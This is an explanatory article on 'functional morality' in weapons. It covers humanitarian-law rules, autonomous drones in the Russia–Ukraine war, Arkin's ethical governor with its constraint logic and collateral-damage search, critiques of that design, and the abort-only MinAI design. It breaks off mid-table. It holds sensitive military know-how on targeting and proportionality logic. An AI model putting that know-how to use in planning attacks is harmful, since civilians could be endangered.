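# Functional morality in weapons: machines built to withhold fire or abort an attack

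## What it means for a weapon to hold its fire

Functional morality in weapons is a weapon's capacity to assess morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them, above all by holding back from an attack. Such a weapon could withhold fire by not releasing a munition it was about to release, or abort an attack already under way, for instance by steering a missile away from its target. It might do either even when a human has ordered the attack. The term "functional morality" comes from *Moral Machines* (2008), by the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Designs range from a software module that vetoes unlawful force to missiles that turn away from a red cross.

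Suppose an officer orders an armed drone to destroy a convoy of military trucks. When the drone arrives twenty minutes later, the trucks have stopped beside a hospital. The order was lawful when the officer gave it, but whether the attack is still lawful depends on a few rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars may be fought.

### The rules that bear on the convoy

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. The trucks are a military objective and the hospital is not, so the drone may aim only at the trucks. But the blast will still reach the wards. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. Trucks taking rockets to a battery that will fire tonight may justify a risk to civilians that trucks full of blankets would not. No treaty gives a ratio, and two conscientious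 commanders could watch the same video and disagree. Hospitals also have special protection, which they lose only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and then normally only after a warning has been ignored.

A driver who climbs out of a truck with raised hands is hors de combat ("out of the fight"), and so are wounded soldiers whom orderlies are carrying towards the door. The law forbids attacking soldiers who have surrendered, been wounded or been captured, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Troops must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may or must use force on a given mission. These can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. For example, a commander might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a medical site without a general's approval.

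Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, deals with facts that change after the order. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target beforehand. A further clause requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This clause does not specify who must act. The Red Cross commentary of 1987 applies it above all to the people who carry out the attack, which makes sense, since a pilot over the target can see what a planner could not. In the convoy case there is no pilot, and if the radio link is also down, only the drone can detect the hospital. The treaty puts no duty on the drone, because treaties bind states and people, but those people can then meet their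 duty only through what they built into the drone.

Holding back can also be a mistake. If the hospital closed years ago and the building is empty, a drone that turns back has made a false abort, which means it has withheld an attack that was lawful and intended. The opposite error is a wrongful engagement, an attack on a person or object that should have been spared. Making the drone quicker to turn back usually reduces wrongful engagements but increases false aborts.

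### Autonomous weapons and what they were doing by late 2026

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and take the US Department of Defense's wording as its model. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold much the same view. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can step in. It does not need to be intelligent, so landmines and missile interceptors have been autonomous weapons for decades.

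Some governments define autonomy differently. In its 2017 doctrine, Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, and said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not plan any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this narrow definition served a political purpose. None of the definitions covers remotely controlled machines. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes one such case, in which human operators controlled the five Ukrainian ground and air robots that killed a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya.

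By late 2026, most autonomy in the war between Russia and Ukraine was partial: an operator chose a target, and software locked on to it in the last stretch of flight. McAuliffe (2026) judged in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield. Two reports, however, describe killings by fully autonomous drones. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in what the company called "Terminator" mode, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). This account rests on the word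 of one drone maker and an inference from the bodies. The evidence is better for 6 July 2026, when Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists what Ukrainian experts found: no antennas, no radio signals from the group of about six drones, a small Nvidia computer, and code that showed which kinds of target the software could recognise. These findings all come from one side in the war. The reporters photographed the computers in two such drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Full autonomy is the most likely explanation for the Zaporizhzhia strike, while the 2024 account is plausible but thinly supported.

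### From operational to functional morality

The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require it to tell a hospital from a barracks. Wallach and Allen rate machines on two separate axes. One is autonomy, or how much the machine does without human direction. The other is ethical sensitivity, or how far it can register and take into account morally relevant facts. A hammer is at zero on both. An aircraft's autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has some sensitivity and almost no autonomy, because it never acts. A landmine would sit near the autopilot, because it needs no operator to set it off and responds to a child's weight as it does to a soldier's.

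Operational morality lies near the bottom of both axes. It is good behaviour that designers fix in advance because they have foreseen the situations the machine will meet. Wallach and Allen give the example of a gun with a childproof catch, which embodies the designer's values but leaves the gun unable to assess anything. Functional morality lies further out, where the machine itself has some capacity to assess a situation and respond. Full moral agency, the kind that people attribute to one another, is in the far corner. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Wallach linked the step from operational to functional morality to the machine's surroundings. In a closed setting, designers can anticipate the challenges and program the responses. Once a system moves into an open setting, or becomes too complex for its designers to predict, it will meet factors they did not plan for.

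The idea reached military planners almost at once. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study funded by the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, applied ideas from Wallach and Allen's book to armed robots. Its goal was a machine that breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, rather than one that never errs. On this account, a robot with operational morality does not need to weigh consequences, work out which rule applies, or rank conflicting rules, because its designers have already done so. Lin and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough for many robots.

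One reason is the growing autonomy of the robots. When a machine must choose among courses of action, they argued, the engineer's ordinary concern for safety becomes a need for moral judgement. Autonomy has grown, though for reasons that have little to do with ethics. NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* explains that jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so many newer systems are shifting towards autonomous operation to keep tracking their targets. Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. But the head of its military AI centre, Tsvok, expects that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026).

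Another reason is that robots will face situations their designers could not anticipate, either because the environment is complex or because someone uses the robot in a setting it was not designed for. The convoy that stops beside a hospital is a mild example, and a drone built to hunt tanks in open country but sent into a city is a more serious one.

The last reason is that as systems become more complex, engineers lose the ability to predict how a robot will respond to new inputs, even when each part works as designed. Machine learning has strengthened this reason since 2008. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, notes that learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices ahead of time.

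These are good reasons to think that designers will fail to foresee some situations, but not to think that a machine can handle the ones they miss. Another answer is to keep weapons in settings that people can foresee. Lin and colleagues partly took this view. They expected military robots to do narrow jobs in circumscribed places for a long time, and thought it would be enough at first to program in the basic relevant rules. They also acknowledged that even a simple rule demands a lot. A robot with a rule against harming the wounded would have to distinguish a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter from someone about to attack him.

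Lin and colleagues discuss the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. No weapon can obey the ban on injury. Asimov himself considered a modified law that kept the ban and dropped the part about inaction, since a robot that had to prevent every harm would never get any work done. Lin and colleagues observe that under this modified law, a robot could start an automatic firing sequence, watch a noncombatant wander into the line of fire, and have no obligation to stop. Article 57 is meant to close the same gap for human beings. A weapon whose rules apply only at launch also has this gap, because it can withhold fire but cannot abort an attack.

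Designers can build functional morality in two broad ways. A top-down approach turns a theory or a code, such as the laws of war, into an algorithm. For example, the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is a software module that checks each proposed lethal action and blocks those that break a rule. A bottom-up approach rewards the machine for good conduct and lets it learn. Language models that decline military tasks get most of their restraint from training.

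In practice, the border between operational and functional morality is blurred. A missile that detects red crosses on roofs has operational morality, because its designers foresaw the red cross. But it would also turn away from a field hospital set up yesterday that no planner knew about, which looks like a little functional morality. It seems best to treat the difference as one of degree, based on how much of the assessment is left to the machine after launch.

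### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

A second classification comes up constantly in writing on this subject. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts machines by what kind of ethical agent they are:

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, and even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time can qualify.
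- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements, and has the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people usually attribute to adult humans.

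Every weapon is an ethical impact agent. Operational morality corresponds roughly to Moor's implicit agents and functional morality to his explicit agents, though Moor asks for more than Wallach and Allen do, because an explicit agent must act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it. He thought research should aim for explicit agents, since full agents were too ambitious and to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". One of his reasons was the growing use of drones and battlefield robots near civilians. He also accepted that people might reasonably withhold some decisions from a robot even if it could make them well. It is disputed whether any weapon that refuses to fire would be more than an implicit agent.

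### A lock, a check on an order, and a check on the machine's own choice

People say that a weapon "refuses" to fire in at least three different situations, and arguments about one of them often slide into another.

A safety lock stops a weapon from firing when a fixed technical condition is met, whoever is in front of it. Examples include the childproof catch and a fuse that keeps a bomb inert until it is a safe distance from the aircraft. The lock protects against accidents and unauthorised users. It would not protect the hospital, because the drone is in working order, an authorised officer is in command, and the range is correct.

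A check on a human's order differs in that a person has picked the target and the machine blocks the attack anyway. Moor points to Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, who must obey commands but cannot kill a human even on command. The drone that turns back from the convoy is a simpler example. Since the machine overrules a person, every false abort also disobeys an order, and Lin and colleagues counted the refusal of an otherwise legitimate order among the worries about military robots. Armed forces will therefore want an override, a human decision that cancels the machine's refusal. An engineer could fit such a check to a missile that a human aims, so a person can favour the check and still oppose autonomous weapons.

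When a weapon checks its own choice of target, no human has ordered an attack on that particular object. Suppose the officer sends an autonomous weapon to destroy any military truck it finds within a ten-kilometre square. One part of its software selects the convoy, and another part blocks the attack because of the hospital. The weapon disobeys nobody, because it is correcting its own selection. This check makes sense only once someone has decided to let a machine select targets. It may make such a weapon less dangerous, but that does not show that the weapon is acceptable.

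A single attack can call for both kinds of check. At Zaporizhzhia, according to Meduza, an operator would have programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software would then have picked out the propane tanks. In Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. A check on the operator's order would have had to establish, before launch or on the way, whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target. A check on the machine's choice would have had to detect people near the tanks in the last seconds of flight, without an operator's help.

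## The ethical governor: a module that vetoes lethal action

The ethical governor checks a machine's own choice of target. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built the prototype at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. The name comes from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program for ethical reasoning by a machine.

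The US Army Research Office paid for the work with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. Arkin told the magazine that the project was "a hard sell" and that the grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the goal as an artificial "conscience" for a robot, with limits drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

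The project began with an online survey of soldiers, roboticists, policymakers and the general public. Of the respondents, 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% objected to autonomous robots taking human life at all. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the survey is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

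### From a proposed attack to the weapon release

Software called the behavioural controller steers the robot and proposes its next action. The governor sits between this controller and the hardware that would carry the action out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it a "bolt-on component", meaning that an engineer could add it to a robot that already has a controller. A proposed attack passes through it in this order:

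1. The controller sends the governor a proposed action, such as dropping a bomb on a group of soldiers.
2. The evidence generator combines the proposal with sensor data, mission data and outside intelligence. It turns all this into short logical statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is close to a medical facility".
3. The generator posts these statements on the blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor can read. It works them out afresh for every proposed action.
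4. The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in the language Lisp, compares the statements with the rules in memory.
5. If the rules allow an attack, the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that keep the harm to civilians acceptable.
6. The lethality permitter is the gate in front of the weapons. If it receives a message to suppress the attack, it replaces the attack with a non-lethal action.

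When the prototype's governor vetoes an attack, the aircraft continues its mission. The governor also reports which rule the attack would have broken, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can choose another course.

Because the permitter controls only the release, the governor cannot abort an attack once the bomb has left the aircraft.

Arkin and colleagues also state the idea formally. Let P be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let P<sub>l-unethical</sub> be the lethal responses that are unethical. The robot must never carry out a response ρ that belongs to P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The governor meets this requirement by mapping every unethical lethal response onto the null response, written ø, which means not firing. If G stands for the governor, then for any lethal response ρ:

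- G(ρ) = ρ, if ρ is in the set of ethical lethal responses
- G(ρ) = ø, otherwise

The 2012 version also allows the governor to swap an unethical response for an acceptable alternative.

A robot that never fires would meet this requirement, so meeting it does not make a weapon useful. It also doesn't guarantee good conduct, because the governor classes an attack as unethical only if it breaks a rule in memory, given the statements on the blackboard. If the sensors miss a hospital, the governor will class an attack beside it as ethical.

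### What a constraint contains

Each rule, or constraint, is a small record. This is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
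| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The interpreter uses each constraint's type, activity flag and logical form. The origin and descriptions let a human operator see why the governor blocked an attack. Another field sorts constraints into classes such as proportionality or discrimination, which helps determine which constraints the program checks first.

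The logical form in this record is broader than the law it represents. It bans attacks on any identified target near cultural property, while the law bans attacks on the property itself. The governor would therefore veto an attack on an enemy tank parked across the road from a museum, even though the tank could be a lawful target.

The constraints are stored in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission and rarely change. Changing them requires "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, such as a ban on attacks outside the mission boundaries or an order to engage enemy convoys.

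Both memories can hold prohibitions, but obligations to fire come only from the rules of engagement. This fits existing law, since no treaty requires a soldier to attack a particular convoy. The separation also lets a commander write new mission rules without changing the legal ones. But every constraint has an activity flag that the designers meant operators to be able to use for overrides, so the separation is not a complete safeguard.

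### When the governor allows fire

The algorithm starts only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists, and a person has accepted responsibility through a separate module called the responsibility advisor. It then runs through four steps:

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, measured against a threshold that people set before the mission. If not, the robot doesn't fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
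2. It evaluates every active prohibition. A single true one is enough to block the attack. If the target turns out to have surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies it as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and the robot replans.
3. It evaluates the obligations. If none is true, the robot does not fire and continues its mission.
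4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack. If it finds one, the robot engages the target.

Every prohibition must therefore be false, and at least one obligation must be true. With prohibitions F<sub>1</sub> to F<sub>m</sub> and obligations O<sub>1</sub> to O<sub>n</sub>, the condition is:

(not F<sub>1</sub>) and (not F<sub>2</sub>) and … and (not F<sub>m</sub>), and also (O<sub>1</sub> or O<sub>2</sub> or … or O<sub>n</sub>)

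Suppose a mission has ten prohibitions and three obligations. These thirteen rules can be true or false in 2<sup>13</sup>, or 8,192, combinations, and only seven of them allow fire. The combinations are not equally likely, but the count shows how strongly the logic favours withholding fire. A governor with no rules in its memory would never fire, because no rule would require it to.

This default of withholding fire protects civilians only against some failures. If someone forgets to load an obligation, the weapon does not fire. But if someone forgets to write a prohibition, the interpreter detects no violation and moves on to the next step. The same happens when a prohibition is in memory but the evidence generator never posts the statement that would make it true.

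### The search for a proportionate attack

For the governor's proportionality step, Arkin adopted a standard from just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law of war. The theory's older principle of double effect excuses the death of innocents if the attacker did not intend it. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued that this condition is too weak. His principle of double intention, which Arkin chose, also requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, even if they must make sacrifices to do so.

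Each target has a rating for military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The prototype uses this table to determine how much collateral damage is acceptable:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The estimator also needs figures for each weapon. These are the ones it uses against a convoy of two to four vehicles:

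| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500lb bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The search begins with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target and rejects any that would break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it calculates a figure labelled "carnage" in the code, an estimate based on structural damage and on casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest figure and compares the result with the table.

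If the harm is acceptable, the search ends and the governor uses that weapon from that position. If the harm is too high, or every position breaks a prohibition, the search moves to a less effective weapon and starts again. If no weapons are left to try, the permitter blocks the attack.

The original main algorithm went straight from "optimise proportionality" to "engage target". Arkin and colleagues later added an explicit condition that the robot engages only if it can achieve proportionality. This looks more like a correction to the outline than a new restraint, because the search could already fail in 2009.

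### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, its own simulator for robot missions. A simulated unmanned aircraft flew a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It was authorized to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The targets had a military necessity of 2. For the demonstration, the controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

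In the first scenario, which the group modelled loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts four relevant statements: the target is identified, is a gathering of soldiers, is within the kill zone, and is close to a cultural landmark. The program counts the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the record above evaluates to true. The interpreter sends its message, the permitter suppresses the attack, and the aircraft flies on.

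The outcome seems humane, but it depended on the gathering's location rather than on its being a funeral. None of the four statements mentions mourning, or relatives who might be standing among the soldiers. If the same people had buried their dead in an open field, the cultural property rule would not have applied.

The second scenario resembles the case of the trucks that stop beside a hospital. The aircraft identifies an enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with a regional hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The interpreter finds no prohibition that rules out the attack at the outset, but it does find an obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", so the governor proceeds to the proportionality search.

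The search starts with the GBU-12. Some release positions would damage the hospital, which breaks a legal prohibition. Others would damage the apartment building, which is more harm than the table allows for this target. The estimator then finds a position from which the bomb spares both buildings and still destroys the convoy. No position avoids civilian casualties altogether, and the people in the taxi may die. The governor still approves the release because the table permits low collateral damage at a necessity of 2.

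The governor gave targets near a cemetery more protection than targets near a hospital, which would surprise an officer who expected the drone to turn back from a hospital. The cemetery rule applies whenever a target is near a cemetery, while the hospital rule, as the demonstration applies it, is broken only if the weapon would damage the building. The governor therefore ruled out every weapon on board against soldiers standing near graves, but allowed at least one against trucks near a hospital. Nothing in the law explains the wider margin for graves.

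The circles on the map are also a problem because, with these weapon figures, a GBU-12 can harm noncombatants 2,000 feet away but damages structures only within 500 feet. A release position can therefore leave the hospital building undamaged while patients and visitors on its grounds are inside the outer circle.

### What the demonstration leaves open

All the weapon figures and the necessity table are hypothetical, and Arkin's group presented them that way. The demonstration consists of two scenarios written by the designers. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies assume targets are identified accurately and supply the relevant information up front. The results show that the program follows its own logic, but not how often it would wrongly abort or attack when using real sensors, or even in a few hundred simulated scenes that its designers had not seen. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape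 of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also found no experimental evaluation of how well Arkin's robots choose between several actions in difficult situations.

A more specific fault is that the search begins with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, so it may never reach a less harmful one. In the convoy scenario, the aircraft was also carrying four Hellfires, each with a noncombatant radius of 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. A Hellfire might well have spared the taxi, but the search never tested one because it had already accepted the bomb.

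This falls short of Walzer's principle, which requires attackers to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not merely to an acceptable level. Article 57 also requires those who plan an attack to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing their weapons.

Because of this fault, the governor may choose a safer attack when the target is less important. If someone had rated the convoy 1 instead of 2, and the order to engage convoys still applied, the table would have forbidden even low collateral damage. The search would then have rejected the bomb and tried the Hellfire, and the governor might have attacked the convoy without endangering the taxi. For a target rated 5, the table permits every level of harm, so the search would move past the first weapon only if all of that weapon's release positions broke a prohibition. The legal duty of proportionality does not exempt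 very important targets.

A programmer could easily make the search test every weapon before choosing, but the program would then need a rule for weighing the chance of success against civilian harm. In the prototype's figures, one Hellfire has a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. If the aircraft fired all four Hellfires and each shot were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59%. Somebody would have to decide whether sparing the people in the taxi justifies lowering the chance of success by 31 percentage points, and the answer would depend on what the convoy was carrying.

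The governor can require an attack as well as veto one. Its algorithm has no branch in which an attack is permitted but optional. The robot holds fire unless an obligation is true, and if one is true and the attack passes the other tests, the next instruction is to engage. A human soldier with permission to shoot can decide that a particular convoy isn't worth attacking. The governor has no such discretion, and the rule against firing without an obligation only partly makes up for this.

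The weapon's restraint therefore depends heavily on the mission rules. If a commander loads several broad orders like "Enemy convoys must be engaged", the weapon will attack whenever its checks don't rule out the attack.

### Whether such a module can judge proportionality

The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the best-known objection in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), which divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. Sharkey gives the example of a strike near a school with 200 children. The right software might mean that fifty die instead of all of them, but that would not settle whether any military advantage could justify killing fifty children.

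The governor's search for a release position belongs to the easy problem. The hard problem is in the necessity table, and the machine does not solve it. People have to decide in advance how important a target is and how much harm each rating can justify. The program then looks up the answer, which is hard to see as the machine assessing proportionality. In Wallach and Allen's terms, this part of the governor is operational morality, because people completed the judgement before the aircraft took off.

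Sharkey also calls the governor a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from perception systems that others have yet to develop. By itself it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. This is correct, and Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurately identifying targets was beyond the state of the art in most situations. But Sharkey goes too far in writing that the software has no inference engine, because the prototype draws conclusions from rules and evidence. It does lack common sense and any method for interpreting a rule in an unusual context or settling a conflict between two laws.

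The philosopher Robert Sparrow explains what a real judgement would require. According to Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, the number of civilian deaths that an attack may knowingly cause depends on:

- the military advantage that destroying the target would serve
- other available ways of attacking the target
- the consequences of not attacking now, including the chance of a later opportunity
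- other ways of achieving the same military objective
- the weapons available for the attack

The governor handles the last of these, but the second only for the aircraft's own weapons. It reduces the first to a number between 1 and 5 and has no information about the other two. If the convoy will pass through empty desert in an hour, waiting would spare the taxi and lose nothing, but neither the table nor the search can account for the desert.

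Sparrow concludes that a computer could hardly make such judgements without human-level general intelligence, because they require understanding the enemy's likely responses and the wider political situation. General-purpose AI models have become far better at reasoning about context since 2016, so this is now a weaker argument against machines in general. It still applies to Arkin's module, which does no reasoning of that kind. In 2020, Nallur similarly stated that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to assess whether a response is proportional.

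Sparrow objects that the whole approach treats ethics as a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, which no list of conditions fully captures. This objection may be too demanding for a governor that only has to enforce law, since soldiers follow a ban on bombing hospitals without settling what makes murder wrong. The objection is strongest for proportionality, because the law gives a standard ("excessive") but leaves the judgement to the person applying it.

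People have trouble with that standard too. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) opposes autonomous weapons, but its paper *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* concedes that commanders have little objective basis for judging what is excessive, apart perhaps from a set of examples. This helps Arkin somewhat, because if commanders are inconsistent, a machine that applies the same table every time at least treats similar cases alike. But if the table is wrong, the machine will repeat the mistake in every attack.

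Arkin's main reply to critics, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, is that a robot should be expected to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do, rather than perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure, and it need not feel anger or fear. Arkin cites a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

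These figures make a good case for a machine that cannot take revenge, but they have much less bearing on proportionality. The survey covered troops' conduct and attitudes towards civilians, not how well officers weigh expected deaths against military advantage. To show that the governor does this better, someone would have to give commanders and the program the same cases and compare their answers.

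Sparrow challenges Arkin's use of human soldiers' conduct as the standard. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers typically kill three. On this view, people may demand full compliance from anyone who uses force, even though they know that soldiers often fall short. Arkin's comparison works only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

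A better answer may be to use the weapon only where proportionality is seldom in question. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons could be reliable in some restricted settings, such as anti-submarine warfare, where few civilian objects are present, or air-to-air combat. The governor's prohibitions could still be useful there, but its collateral damage estimator would seldom be needed. The restriction would also exclude cases like the convoy between the hospital and the apartment building.

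In the same article, Arkin calls the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and lists "daunting problems", including how to turn international law into a form machines can use and how to build perception that distinguishes combatants from noncombatants better than people do. The governor addresses part of the first problem but depends on a solution to the second.

### What became of the design

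Arkin's group also built a module that simulates guilt by restricting the robot's weapons after unexpected civilian harm. Arkin delivered the final report in September 2009 without knowing whether the US Department of Defense would use the system. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," he told Communications of the ACM. The published military work since then has remained in simulation.

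Arkin had intended the architecture to be general, and he told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening Ethical Governor" for health care. As Dennis and Fisher explain, people with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss many of the usual signs of their feelings, which can lead to stigma and worse care. Shim and Arkin (2017) therefore adapted the governor to monitor conversations between patients and caregivers.

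The health care version keeps the division between evidence and rules. One part detects cues such as raised voices and turns them into logical statements, and another compares these with rules about prohibited and obligatory behaviour. If a patient starts yelling, for example, the robot can respond with words or a gesture. According to Nallur, the rules came from medical literature, and the robot could put the patient's safety ahead of its other obligations. The military governor blocks its own robot's intended actions, whereas this one acts only when people in the room break a rule. It also has more time to reason than the military version, and a mistaken intervention causes only an awkward moment.

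Arkin later returned to weapons through ASIMOV, a programme of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Arkin and Wagner, with colleagues from Penn State and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, propose a score for this purpose in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it improves on that minimum.

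The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. This time the plan is to simulate many variants of the mission, which would partly address the complaint about two hand-made scenarios. The scoring system would assess a weapon before deployment but would not itself veto an attack. The governor was supposed to apply Walzer's principle of double intention in every strike. The principle is now optional, and a weapon that follows it gets the letter A after its number.

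## Weapons that only abort: protected symbols, places and surrender

Arkin's governor has to evaluate a whole rulebook and then search for a proportionate way to attack. A smaller module could leave those decisions to people and check only for a few signs that an attack is a mistake. The Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call this design MinAI, for "minimally-just" autonomy using artificial intelligence. Galliott, a former naval officer who works on military ethics, and Scholz, a defence scientist, were responding to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they understood to want a complete ban on AI in weapons. Such a ban would also rule out a missile that recognises a red cross and turns away.

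### How the minimal design works

People choose the target and send its details to the weapon, which never selects a target itself. The weapon then checks the area that the attack will affect for protected symbols, protected locations, signs of surrender (including beacons), and anyone or anything hors de combat. It could recognise a hospital from its markings or from preloaded coordinates. If any of these appears unexpectedly, the weapon aborts the attack despite the order and follows a failsafe. For a missile, that might mean diving into empty ground.

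MinAI aborts when a protected symbol appears "unexpectedly", so a hospital that the planners have already weighed does not trigger an abort. Suppose they know that the trucks are parked 300 metres from a hospital, have judged the attack proportionate, and have chosen a small warhead and an approach that keeps the blast away from the wards. A weapon that aborted at every red cross would cancel their decision because of something they already knew. If the trucks moved after the order and nobody had considered a hospital, the same red cross would trigger an abort.

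Galliott and Scholz added this condition partly because an enemy might paint a false emblem on a weapons depot. Once planners discover the trick, they can treat the emblem as expected, and the weapon will ignore it.

The condition also means that MinAI can prevent attacks planned in ignorance of a protected site, but not attacks that result from bad judgement. If the planners knew about the hospital and wrongly decided that it had lost its protection, the weapon will still attack. A commander who disliked aborts could list every nearby hospital as expected, so that the weapon would not abort for any of them.

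In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan that was on the military's No Strike List (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021, *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*). A MinAI weapon would have ignored that hospital if it treated everything in the military's databases as expected. The weapon needs a record of what people considered for this particular attack, which may be much less than what their organisation has on file.

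The weapon also logs each abort so that people can review it. Galliott and Scholz suggest checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, which could expose false ones. A missile usually destroys its memory when it crashes, so it would have to transmit the log first. The log can reveal false aborts, but reviewers would also need sensor records from completed attacks to find emblems that the weapon missed.

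### Why Galliott and Scholz call MinAI a duty and MaxAI an option

Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with MaxAI, or "maximally-just" autonomy, which reasons about everything ethically permissible. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced MaxAI prototype.

| | MinAI | MaxAI |
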